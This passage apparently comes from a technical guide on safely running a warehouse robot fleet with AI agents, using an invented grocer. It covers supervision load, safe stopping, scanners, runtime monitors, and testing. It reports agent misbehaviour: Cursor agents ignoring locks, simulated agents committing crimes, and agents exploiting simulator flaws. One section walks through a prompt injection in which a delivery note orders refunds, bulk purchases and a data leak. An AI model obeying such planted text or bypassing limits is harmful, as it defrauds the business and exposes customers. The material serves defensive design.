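With 100 requests an hour from 200 robots, each robot works alone for about 120 minutes and then needs one minute of help, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can handle, is 121. If a fault makes each robot need help every ten minutes, the fan-out falls to 11, and the grocer's three people can handle only 33 robots. No single ratio of robots to people is safe in all conditions. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that requests never overlap and that people switch between robots instantly.

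For software agents, the number of decisions matters more than the number of agents. If each of the grocer's six agents asks for an approval every two minutes, and a proper review takes one minute, the reviews occupy three people full time. A team of three would have no spare time, so it could never clear the backlog from a burst of requests unless it started approving them without reading them.

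People can also give the wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report doesn't link the mistake to workload, but a person with 60 robots waiting has more reason to hurry.

### When stopping causes harm

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when it cannot continue safely. Whether standing still is safe depends on where and when the system stops, though engineers often treat it as safe. At Erith, around 800 people had to leave the building during the fire, and a robot stopped in a fire exit could have trapped some of them.

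| Stopped | Possible harm | Safe state | If the system can't reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a fire exit | People can't escape | In a marked bay, away from exits, with its motors off | Staff release the brakes and push it clear |
| Vehicle on a fast road | Other drivers hit it, or passengers step into traffic | Off the carriageway with its hazard lights on and staff talking to the passengers | Hazard lights on while police or staff protect the lane |
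| Booking after payment but before confirmation | The customer pays for a slot that someone else gets | Slot still on hold, payment marked for checking, no second charge | Staff confirm the booking or refund it before picking begins |

The right response also depends on what has failed. A robot that has lost only its network connection can still use its scanner to drive slowly to a bay, but a robot whose scanner has failed should stop at once. A disconnected robot continues to the end of its released route section, so the grocer's fleet manager should never end a section in a doorway, and should let a robot go through one only when there is room on the other side.

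For road vehicles, the industry's term for a safe state is "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't count as a vehicle that can manage without a person. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. The office points out that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the assistant's advice.

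A halted booking can do harm even though it blocks no one's way, because its hold can lapse while the payment system is down. The reservation system should extend the hold until the payment system shows whether the payment went through. The hold can't last indefinitely, because vans have to leave. For a six o'clock delivery, staff might have until four o'clock to confirm the booking or return the money.

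### Shutting down in stages

If the grocer cuts power to all its robots at the first sign of trouble, they stop wherever they happen to be. A staged shutdown gives them time to reach safe positions. It would begin by closing new delivery slots and holding back new picking tasks. Robots would then finish their current task or put down their load, and drive to their bays in groups, starting with those near exits. The fleet manager would shut down last, because the robots need it to avoid jamming on the way. A robot with a person in its path must still stop immediately at any stage of the shutdown.

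The San Francisco case shows why the shutdown should start early. Waymo closed its service almost an hour after requests surged, then directed cars to park and return to depots in waves. But the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, when the service had closed to new passengers but cars were still on the streets.

The grocer could set a trigger for a shutdown in advance. Three people can answer 15 one-minute requests in five minutes, so the fleet manager might stop sending out robots when more than 15 requests are waiting. A low trigger will sometimes halt deliveries for a problem that would have cleared by itself. If robots need ten minutes to reach their bays, the shutdown also has to begin while every robot has more than ten minutes of charge left.

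### Restarting and working by hand

When the fault is over, the records may no longer match the real state of the robots and orders. Staff may have pushed robots aside or taken crates off them, and payments may have gone through without a confirmation. If the grocer switches everything on together, the dispatch agent will send out the whole fleet to handle three hours of late orders. Amazon's systems had a similar backlog while recovering from the October 2025 outage.

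The databases should come back first, so that software can settle unfinished payments and holds. Next, each robot should report its position and load, and staff should check any that don't match the record. The fleet manager can then release 20 robots, beginning with those that block others, and add more as long as requests for help stay low. The agents should return last, once the records are correct, and new slots should open only when the late orders are under control. This is slow, since a fleet released in ten groups of 20, with a five-minute check after each, takes 50 minutes to return.

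While the fleet is stopped, staff can fill some orders by hand. Suppose the warehouse normally fills 240 orders an hour and ten staff can each pick six an hour. Together they can fill 60, a quarter of the usual number, so the grocer has to decide which customers to serve first and tell the others quickly. Staff need a recent copy of the orders and shelf locations that they can read without the cloud service. They should not walk onto the floor until someone has isolated the robots from power, because a robot that regains its connection might start to move.

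The grocer shouldn't rely on the fire brigade to clear its robots. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who leads the city's emergency department, said city crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars. Waymo agreed at the hearing that it relied on them too much. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman proposed that the company hold mock disaster drills with city officials. The grocer could run a drill with the network switched off and a robot standing in a fire exit, and time how long the night shift takes to find the robot and push it clear.

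## Safety limits enforced outside the agents

The grocer in our invented example needs every robot to stop when a technician steps in front of it, even if an agent has just told it to speed up. The usual principle is that an agent may propose any action, but a simpler component that the agent can't change allows or blocks it. On a robot, this component is the safety layer, which reads a scanner and controls the brakes. For delivery slots and stock, it is the gatekeeper.

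If the floor map stores the speed limit for each area and the robot-dispatch agent can edit the map, the agent could raise the limits to clear late orders. The robots would obey the new limits. The grocer should therefore store the limits separately and let only named engineers edit them. Telling the agent not to change them isn't enough, as Cursor found when its agents ignored locks.

### From the scanner to the brake

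A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers mark out two areas in front of the robot. In the drive maker Lenze's example, *9400 with SM301*, an object in the outer "warning field" slows the machine, and an object in the inner "protective field" stops it. Only an ordinary signal triggers the slowdown, so the protective field should be long enough for the machine to stop from full speed.

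For the grocer's robots, that means a field longer than their stopping distance of 1.4 m at 2 m/s. That distance includes a 0.2-second delay, part of which is the scanner's reaction time. The scanner in Pilz's *Safety laser scanner PSENscan* can monitor a protective field of up to 5.5 m and reacts in 62 milliseconds, which would leave 138 milliseconds for the controller and brakes to respond. By default, a scanner has to detect an object in two sweeps in a row, according to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*. Requiring more sweeps prevents some false alarms from dust, but if each sweep takes 30 milliseconds, every extra one adds 6 cm to the field at 2 m/s.

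Scanners can also switch to a shorter field when the robot slows down. At 1 m/s, the grocer's robots need only 0.45 m to stop. But if a faulty wheel sensor reports 1 m/s when the robot is travelling at 2 m/s, the field is almost a metre too short, so the speed measurement has to be as reliable as the scanner.

Speed limits can vary by zone. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless trucks (*Industrial trucks*, 2023), defines a confined zone as an enclosed space that keeps people out, and a restricted zone as one that keeps out unauthorised people. The grocer might allow 2 m/s in a confined zone, 1 m/s where technicians walk and 0.3 m/s beside the packing stations. A robot that can't confirm which zone it is in should use the lowest limit.

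A protective stop happens automatically, while an emergency stop requires someone to press a button. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, the standard also requires the brakes to engage if the power fails or the robot loses control of its speed or steering, and the robot to stop if it exceeds its rated speed.

### How often the stop may fail

Another standard, ISO 13849, grades safety functions from level a to level e by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they wouldn't work when needed. The table uses the ranges in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* and assumes that each of the grocer's 200 robots runs 6,000 hours a year.

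| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 12 to 120 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 3.6 to 12 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.012 to 0.12 |

Pilz's scanner is suitable for performance level d. At the least reliable end of that level, about one robot a year would lose its protective stop. This would injure someone only if they stepped in front of that robot before anyone found the fault, so testing the stop at the start of every shift reduces the risk.

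The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. If the scanner, the controller and the brakes each fail dangerously 0.4 times per million hours, each part meets level d. Together they fail dangerously 1.2 times per million hours, which meets only level c.

These rates cover parts that break down, but not an engineer's mistake in making the protective field too short or a software fault that all 200 robots share. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a multi-agent system for engineering work, reports that identical software faults are the main common-cause concern for digital controls in nuclear plants. The established defence is to use different designs.

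### What the standards cover

| Standard | Current edition | Covers | Limits of its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023, with a new edition in draft | Driverless trucks, including mobile robots, and the areas where they operate | Excludes public areas and trucks guided only by rails |
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | 2025 | Industrial robots, such as robot arms, and their installation | Excludes the hazards of movement when an arm rides on a mobile base |
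| R15.08, Parts 1 to 3 (US) | 2020, reaffirmed in 2026; 2023; 2026 | Mobile robots, their installation in fleets, and their use | Part 1 is mainly for sites where people have training in working with the robots |
| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | The reliability of safety functions | Doesn't decide which functions a site needs |

The biggest gap for a fleet run by agents is in the draft of the new ISO 3691-4. The scope in ISO's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification. Part 4* excludes hazards related to the "supervisory function", corruption and "self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as AI. The 2023 edition's scope doesn't list these exclusions. ISO (2026) took comments on the draft from 21 June to 19 August, so the wording may still change. If it doesn't, a robot could meet the standard even if the fleet manager sends it into a blocked fire exit. The robot would still have to stop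 for people, but the grocer would need to assess the fleet manager and the dispatch agent separately.

R15.08 partly fills this gap. Part 2 covers fleets as well as single robots and requires companies to assess each site's risks before installing robots, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. Part 3, which A3 (2026) published in April, covers how users should manage changes to the robots or their surroundings. The grocer could reasonably treat a new language model for the dispatch agent as such a change. ANSI reports that Part 1 still has its 2020 text because the reaffirmation made no technical changes.

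Standards can also leave gaps when two machines are combined. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) would apply to a fixed arm that packs crates, but if the grocer mounted the same arm on a mobile robot, the grocer would need another standard for the hazards of driving. ISO has also added cybersecurity requirements to Part 1, but only where cybersecurity affects safety.

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849 renamed the failure measure but did not change its technical meaning, according to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives a more precise way to calculate the measure.

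### Taking control from a planner

A scanner reacts to what is already in front of the robot, while runtime assurance checks a planned action before the robot takes it. A monitor predicts whether the action would keep the robot within safe bounds and, if not, hands control to a simple, verified fallback. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. It is useful because engineers can't yet fully verify realistic systems that include learned components, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

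Suppose a learned planner proposes a speed v for the robot every 0.1 seconds, and the nearest obstacle is at distance d. The monitor allows the proposal only if

d ≥ 0.1v + 0.2v + v²/4 + 0.3

The first term is how far the robot travels before the next check. The next two add up to its stopping distance, given a 0.2-second delay and braking at 2 m/s². The last is a margin of 0.3 m. At 2 m/s, the right side is 1.9 m.

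If a pallet is 2 m ahead, the monitor lets the robot continue at 2 m/s. At the next check the pallet is 1.8 m away, so the monitor hands control to the fallback, which brakes. The robot travels another 1.4 m and stops 0.4 m from the pallet.

The rule assumes a dry floor and an obstacle that stays still. If spilled milk halves the braking, the robot hits the pallet at about 1.1 m/s. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would cover another 2.1 m before the robot stopped, so the rule would have to require 4 m of clear space. Robots would then brake often near the packing stations.

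The rule can also be stricter than necessary. If a robot is moving at 1 m/s with a pallet 1.5 m ahead and the planner proposes 2 m/s, the monitor triggers the brakes, although continuing at 1 m/s would be safe. A safety filter would instead reduce the proposed speed to just under 1.7 m/s. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters can cause chattering, which is rapid switching between commands. Their Simplex design adjusts its safe region to current conditions and chooses among several fallbacks. It kept the system safe when they introduced faults.

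The fallback helps only if it doesn't fail along with the planner. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can make both fail. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says engineers must also check for shared power, processors, communications and memory, and show that the monitor detects hazards early enough.

### A hostile note in a booking

Suppose someone places a £60 order and uses the delivery note to tell the customer-order agent to refund the last 500 orders to a new card, have the restocking agent buy 2,000 cases of champagne, and email the customer list to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat as information.

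The grocer should assume that its agents will sometimes obey an attacker's instructions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research in which attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The table shows how limits outside the agents would contain the damage.

| Limit | What it would prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
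| Narrow permissions: the agent can refund only the order it is handling, to the original card, and can't open the customer list | Other refunds, payment to the new card and theft of the list | The attacker gets £60 back and perhaps the groceries too |
| Separate credentials for each agent | Supplier orders under the customer-order agent's login; staff can also block that agent without stopping the other five | Other agents act on messages it has already sent |
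| Verified sender: the supplier-order system accepts purchase requests only if the stock agent has signed them | A purchase request from the customer-order agent, even if it claims to be the stock agent | The customer-order agent deceives the stock agent, which signs the request |
| A cap of £500 a day on each product | All but three cases of champagne, at £150 each | The grocer buys £450 of champagne it doesn't need |
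| Human approval for emails to outside addresses and other irreversible acts | An immediate leak | A hurried reviewer approves it |

A spending cap has to cover all agents' orders together, with the money reserved in advance. Request quotas would also slow repeated attempts.

Limits like these are easy to enforce because they involve amounts, identities and permissions. Judging whether an action makes sense is harder. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents want to make to cloud systems. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but the assessment of what a change means is only probably right.

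Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three abilities in the same session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing records or communicating externally. The customer-order agent has all three, since it reads notes, sees addresses and changes bookings. The grocer could replace most notes with a menu of choices such as "leave at the door". Customers would still need a text field for gate codes, but the software could show that field only to the driver.

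Such defences can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research in which one system that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. They also cite a study in which signed messages and other checks between agents cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. At that rate, a determined attacker would still get through after a few dozen attempts, so the grocer needs the caps as well.

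### A simulated town with enforced rules

On 30 November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published a simulation of limits placed between agents. Ten agents, all using the same Grok model, lived in a town where they could work, talk, vote and use 39 tools. Four of the tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The researchers did 79 main runs in four studies, each run lasting two or three simulated days.

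When software blocked all four crime tools, no crimes occurred. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made no meaningful difference. Punishment also worked poorly in the second study, where agents committed 191 crimes over five runs without enforcement and 260 or 267 with punishment, depending on the type of evidence used. Victims had to walk to a police station to complain, and few did. When they could report from anywhere, signed records proved 92% of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%. Even so, agents typically committed another crime within a simulated hour of being punished.

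The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the system and judged complaints. In others, each organisation checked the signed record for itself, and an action needed approval from other organisations before it took effect. The table shows totals for five runs of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Crimes | Innocent agents punished |
|---|---|---|
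| Honest central host | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 times |
| Shared record, no cheating | 0 | 0 |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 |

These results are not very surprising, because an agent can't commit a crime with a tool that the software always blocks, and the researchers expected the shared record to stop the scripted cheating. They also designed the system they were testing, and nobody tried to break into it. In the two punishment studies, one agent with the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" in its profile committed 86% to 90% of the crimes, so those studies provide little evidence about ordinary agents.

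Agents that reach a cap on one action may switch to another. In one run of the simulation, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching. At the grocer, an agent that reaches its refund cap might issue vouchers instead, so one cap should cover both. Preventing crime also didn't keep every town working. One strict run ended with only three agents alive because the others had run out of energy.

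An honest central host prevented crime as well as the shared record did, so the grocer's gatekeeper is enough for the grocer's own six agents. A supplier has more reason to keep its own copy of a signed record, because without one it can't tell whether the grocer has altered an order.

### Should AI have any role in safety functions?

EHS Today argues that AI may plan a robot's route but should never be responsible for stopping the robot before it reaches a worker. Nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation, so the stop should follow fixed logic that engineers can verify. Replacing the scanner with AI would also require showing how often the AI fails. Proving by test driving alone that it has less than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours without such a failure. The grocer's whole fleet would need two and a half years to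 drive that long, and a new version of the model could restart the count.

The opposing view has more support in aviation, where guidance allows learned components if they are independently verified, according to *GURU*, although the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. Some warehouses already use AI cameras to monitor safety, according to Supply Chain Connect's *The Unseen Dangers of Integrating AI Into Physical Warehouse Systems*. A camera could detect hazards that a scanner misses. For example, a scanner beam 20 cm above the floor may pass under an arm reaching out from a shelf.

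EHS Today's own example shows that fixed rules can fail too. In 2018, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot worked as designed, but its safety system didn't account for what it was carrying.

The grocer can use AI without relying on it for the protective stop. An AI camera could signal a robot to slow down or stop, but could never cancel a stop or raise a speed limit. If the AI missed a person, the scanner would work as before. This arrangement is safe only if technicians don't start taking more risks because they trust the camera, and if an unnecessary stop can't itself cause harm.

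### When one limit defeats another

Suppose a technician is kneeling in a narrow aisle and a robot approaches from each end. Both robots' scanners detect the technician, and both robots stop correctly. But they now block both ways out, so the technician is trapped if one robot's battery starts to smoke. They could also keep a third robot from leaving the aisle.

The fleet manager could prevent this by keeping one end of an aisle clear whenever a person is inside. As a backup, staff could push a robot out by hand. A robot could also reverse away from the person at very low speed, but only if it has a rear scanner.

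Protective fields can also interfere with each other. *How AGV protective fields influence productivity* explains that longer fields cause more stops near other vehicles. If two robots stop at a crossing, each inside the other's field, neither can restart by itself. Lengthening the fields for extra safety would cause more of these standstills, and staff would have to walk onto the floor more often to clear them.

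Checks on individual movements may also miss a problem with the trip as a whole. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime monitors check local safety, such as avoiding collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its task. At the grocer, a monitor could approve every metre of a robot's trip into a long aisle even though the robot lacks the charge to get back out. The robot would then block the aisle without having broken any rule.

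Limits on money can have similar effects. If the grocer has to cancel 60 orders of £60 each, it owes £3,600 in refunds. A cap of £2,000 a day would allow only 33 of them, so someone needs the authority to raise the cap that day. Blocking an agent's login after a hostile note can also leave a customer charged without a booking, unless ordinary software can complete the refund.

Testing each limit separately won't reveal these conflicts. Ten limits form 45 pairs, few enough for engineers to check by hand. They should also consider how two copies of the same limit interact, as the case of the trapped technician shows.

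## Testing the agents together

Testing the invented grocer's six agents one at a time can't reveal faults in how they interact. The grocer could test all 57 possible groups of two or more agents, but each group may behave differently depending on timing. If two agents each take three steps, such as reading a record, deciding and writing, the steps can happen in 20 different orders. For all six agents there are about 137 billion orders, and including customers' assistants or deliberate faults in the tests would add more cases.

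Many of those orders are equivalent because swapping steps that touch unrelated records has no effect. The grocer can therefore start with slots, stock and warehouse tasks, which three parties can change. It can also use several kinds of test, beginning with cheap, artificial ones. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend simulation, then testing in isolation, then a small pilot and finally monitored deployment. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, they advise finding out why before continuing.

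### Checking every order of events

A model checker is a program that explores every state a small description of a system can reach. Engineers write down the starting state, the steps each agent can take and a rule that must always hold. The checker tries every possible step from the starting state, then repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If a state breaks the rule, the checker lists the steps that led to it.

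Two agents, A and B, might both try to book the only free delivery slot. Each checks the slot and, if it was free, books it without checking again. The system can reach 11 states, and in one of them both agents have booked. A model checker would list the four steps that lead to this double booking: A checks, B checks, A books, B books. If a gatekeeper checks and books in a single step, the system can reach only five states, and none is a double booking.

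Whether a model reveals a race condition depends on what the engineers treat as a single step. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a small model of the race that began Amazon's October 2025 outage. At first, the model treated everything an Enactor, the component that applies DNS plans, did with a plan as one step, and the race could not occur. The race appeared once the author split the work into receiving the plan, applying it and cleaning up old plans.

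Ordinary tests could easily miss that race. Craig Howard, an engineer on the affected database, said a unit test might run a million times without producing the sequence, according to the automatically generated transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

Researchers have begun to apply model checking to language-model agents. *S-Bus*, from May 2026, describes software that sits between agents and their shared records. The software rejects an agent's change if it detected the agent reading another record that has since changed. A checker explored all 20,763,484 states of the protocol for three agents and found no violations. The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents, so the four-agent check allowed fewer versions and retries. It covered 2,811,301 states and also found no violations. A separate machine-checked proof covers any number of agents but relies on one basic mathematical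 assumption that the proof tool could not confirm.

In June 2026, Khan, who also wrote *S-Bus*, published work on detectors that check a record of agents' actions for four faults, including decisions based on outdated data and actions that take effect in the wrong order. A proof tool verified 274 statements about the detectors and the software that prevents the faults. Together, these statements show that a detector reports a fault exactly when the fault's formal definition applies. The grocer could run detectors like these on its logs every night.

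### What a checked protocol leaves out

Khan's proofs assume that an agent given the same data and tools always produces the same output. Some software enforces this by replaying recorded results, but a language model may answer differently each time. Suppose an agent reads an outdated delivery address and writes a booking. It might have written the same booking with the current address, so we can't tell from the log alone whether the outdated address affected the result. Khan acknowledges this problem and says that only part of the guarantee holds when outputs vary.

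A protocol can also work as intended and still produce a bad result. In one *S-Bus* experiment, several agents wrote to the same record. When the software preserved every agent's contribution, the finished record contradicted itself in every trial, compared with 86% of trials when later changes overwrote earlier ones. Another language model judged the contradictions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if one agent writes "deliver to the door" and another writes "leave with a neighbour", keeping both gives the driver conflicting instructions.

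The program may not match the model that engineers checked. Howard said that Amazon's original design was correct, but small details of the code had diverged from it over the years. Even a formal model from the start might not have prevented the outage. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes an Amazon tool that checks for such differences by comparing a running system's logs with its formal specification.

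Some proofs also guarantee less than an operator needs. Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, used coding agents to write a route planner for warehouses run with equipment from KNAPP, an automation company. They proved, under stated assumptions, that robots using it don't collide and that every accepted task finishes in finite time unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The second proof sets no deadline, so an order could still finish too late for its delivery. An early version also followed the rule meant to ensure progress so strictly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders.

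### Simulated warehouses

A simulation can measure speed as well as correctness. The final version of the KNAPP planner completed 775 orders an hour with 65 simulated robots, 59% more than the 488 completed by the company's own planner, which engineers had tuned for that building. The simulator included the robots' shapes, their acceleration and the varying times at which they start and finish movements. But the planners were compared only in simulation, so a live warehouse might not gain as much.

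*Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (2025) says most tests of multi-robot planners use oversimplified robot models and ignore variation in how long movements take. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues found that leading methods often struggled when the simulator included realistic movement, a changing stream of orders and random failures. A planner that performs best in a simple simulator may therefore be the wrong choice for a real warehouse.

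Simulator accuracy matters more when AI agents do the tuning. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to adapt a general planner to a simulated floor based on an existing warehouse. An agent searching for the highest score may find a shortcut that works only because the simulator is wrong, for example because it lets robots turn instantly. Tang and colleagues expect experts to spend more of their effort on good performance measures and on fast simulators that match the real problem.

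Little published evidence shows how well simulated fleets match live ones. In its DeepFleet tests, Amazon compared only one-minute forecasts with real robot movements. The grocer could make its own comparison by simulating a past day and checking whether jams appear in the same aisles as they did that day.

Simulation is also useful for studying retry storms and similar overloads. Brooker and Desai explain that the usual formal checks don't fully capture these failures, and that Amazon increasingly uses simulation for them. The grocer could add simulated assistants until retries take up most of the database's capacity, then remove half of the assistants and see whether the system recovers.

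### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers of a booking agent in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They gave 165 airline and retail tasks to 451 people and to 31 language models acting as customers. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all the details at once and were less likely than people to complain when something went wrong. People wrote only a short message in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for one simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used the same set of tasks, also found simulated customers to be unreliable substitutes for people.

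The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing a role, so real customers may behave differently again. Each conversation also involved only one agent, so the study did not test what happens when 300 customers compete for ten slots.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor when there is less reason to trust the simulation. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% with the most favourable simulator, so a factor of about 1.6 would have been enough. A factor doesn't help when a simulation produces no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. The grocer should then multiply the highest failure rate consistent with seeing none in that many runs.

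### Replaying past demand

The grocer can test its agents by replaying the orders from its busiest Friday last December with their original timing. It knows how many deliveries were late that day, so it can compare the agents' results with that number.

The main weakness is that the recorded shoppers can't react. If the agents offer fewer six o'clock slots than the old system did, nobody knows which shoppers would have chosen seven o'clock and which would have gone elsewhere. If the pricing agent halves the price of strawberries, the recorded shoppers still buy the same number. The December orders also came mostly from people, while next December's may come from assistants that check for slots every ten seconds.

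Replays also help engineers investigate failures. If the grocer records every reply from the language model and the order in which messages arrived, engineers can repeat a faulty run exactly, then change one delay and see whether the fault disappears. But if they change an agent's instructions, the recorded replies no longer apply and the model has to generate new ones.

### Faults and delays on purpose

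Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92% of catastrophic failures began with incorrect handling of a non-fatal error. Amazon ran 733 experiments with deliberate faults on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

The grocer's agents need similar tests while they are all running:

| Deliberate fault | What should happen | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the reply to a successful booking | The agent retries with the same key | A second booking |
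| Delay one agent's stock update by 30 seconds | The gatekeeper rejects the outdated update | A lost correction |
| Stop an assistant while it has a hold | The hold lapses on time | A slot that stays off sale |
| Enter 480 cartons instead of 48 | Two failed picks halt sales | A discount that continues after someone corrects the count |
| Disconnect 20 robots | They finish their released sections and stop clear of exits | A blocked doorway |

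These faults may be harmless individually but serious in combination. For instance, a reply may be lost while the system is recovering from a database failure, when every agent is already retrying. Five faults form ten pairs, so the grocer can test each at least once. Engineers should also vary when each fault occurs, because losing a reply matters only after the system has made the booking.

The test should include the tools that staff would use for repairs. In the October 2025 outage, many of Amazon's recovery tools relied on a working Enactor, the part that had failed. On a warehouse floor, technicians should stand clear and use a dummy for any test of the protective stop.

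This method can find only faults that someone thought to introduce. To cover more of them, Reid and colleagues suggest adding a malfunctioning agent to the group, withholding information from one agent or giving two agents contradictory goals.

### Trial running without power to act

In a trial of this kind, often called shadow mode, the agents receive live data and propose actions, but the existing system makes all the decisions. The grocer can see how its agents handle misspelt addresses, incomplete records and a real Friday rush, without risk to any order. Staff can compare the proposals with what they did.

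Shadow mode is least useful for showing how agents affect each other, because their proposals aren't carried out. Suppose the restocking agent proposes an order for 160 cartons of oat milk. No order appears in the record, so an hour later the agent proposes the same order again. The log then shows a fault that wouldn't occur in normal operation. Shadow mode can also hide real faults. If the robot-dispatch agent proposes sending 50 more robots onto the floor, the robots don't move, so any crowding they would cause in the aisles goes undetected.

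The grocer could apply the proposals to a copy of its records, so that each agent sees what the others have done. The copy soon drifts from the real records, since it contains orders that no supplier received and slots that real shoppers have since taken. Resetting it every night limits the drift, but then the trial can't reveal problems that build up over several days.

### Staged release

Only a live release shows how customers and robots respond to the agents' actions. The grocer could start with one delivery area and 20 robots. The robots should work in a closed-off tenth of the floor, since they would rarely meet if they had all of it. This test would still miss traffic that builds up between areas. Because extra robots can reduce output on a crowded floor, the grocer should add them in small steps.

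Adding agents one at a time makes faults easier to trace, since a new problem probably involves the newest agent. But some faults appear only when all six are running. A sensible compromise is to add the agents one by one in the first area, then move the complete group to the next.

Amazon released its fix for the October outage in stages. According to Howard, engineers had validated it by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October and extended it to every region by 28 October.

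A pilot can look safer than full operation because people watch it closely. Reid and colleagues warn that extra human oversight may mask coordination problems that emerge later. If a technician moves a stuck robot five times a day without reporting it, the record may show no deadlocks. The grocer should count every such correction and run the last part of the pilot with the staffing it intends to keep.

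The grocer should also decide in advance when to roll back to the earlier system. One failure of a protective stop should be enough to trigger it. The limit for late deliveries needs to allow for chance. If 2% of orders are normally late, a pilot of 500 orders will average ten late ones. Rolling back when more than 15 are late would cause a false alarm about one time in twenty and catch a doubling of the rate about 85% of the time. Late orders often share a cause, such as a broken van, so the real false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

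Rolling back the software doesn't reverse what the agents have already done. The old system must be able to read their bookings, and someone has to review their supplier orders and discounts. The grocer should practise the whole process before the first live stage, while there is no pressure to reopen quickly.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This equals 5% when np is about 3. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of

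p ≤ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure.

*S-Bus* applies this rule to 427,308 conflicts between agents, none of which corrupted a record, and gets an upper bound of about seven corruptions per million conflicts. The tests covered S-Bus and two ordinary databases. The bound applies only to the kind of fault and the workloads tested, so a grocer with different agents and records can't assume it holds for their own system.

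If 200 robots run for 150 hours without a fault, they complete 30,000 robot-hours. For faults that strike each robot independently, the upper bound is

3 / 30,000 = one in 10,000 robot-hours

For common-cause failures that stop the whole fleet, the other 199 robots add no evidence. The same test lasted only 150 hours, and the bound is

3 / 150 = one in 50 hours

If the fleet runs 6,000 hours a year, each bound allows up to 120 events a year, which means 120 stopped robots in one case and 120 stops of the whole warehouse in the other.

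A fleet-wide fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours has an 86% chance of not appearing during the test. To conclude that such faults occur no more than once in 1,000 hours, the grocer would need 3,000 hours without one, or half a year of operation. Adding robots would not shorten that time. The grocer can test known causes sooner, for example by disconnecting the network on purpose, but this shows how the fleet responds, not how often the network fails.

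A thousand simulated replays of the same Friday test the agents against a thousand sets of random delays and model replies, but only one day's demand. If the runs all use the same incorrect map, they also share its errors.

A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new system, and earlier successes may not apply to it. Reid and colleagues likewise say that changing an agent's instructions or tools effectively creates a different agent. The grocer would lose months of evidence if it updated the language model every few weeks, so it should group updates and repeat the most important tests after each group.

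### Published tests of several agents

Published safety tests rarely resemble the grocer's situation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 tests published up to March 2026. Nine focused on interactions between agents, including collusion and manipulation during negotiation. Only five of the 40 used live systems or real tools in isolated computer environments.

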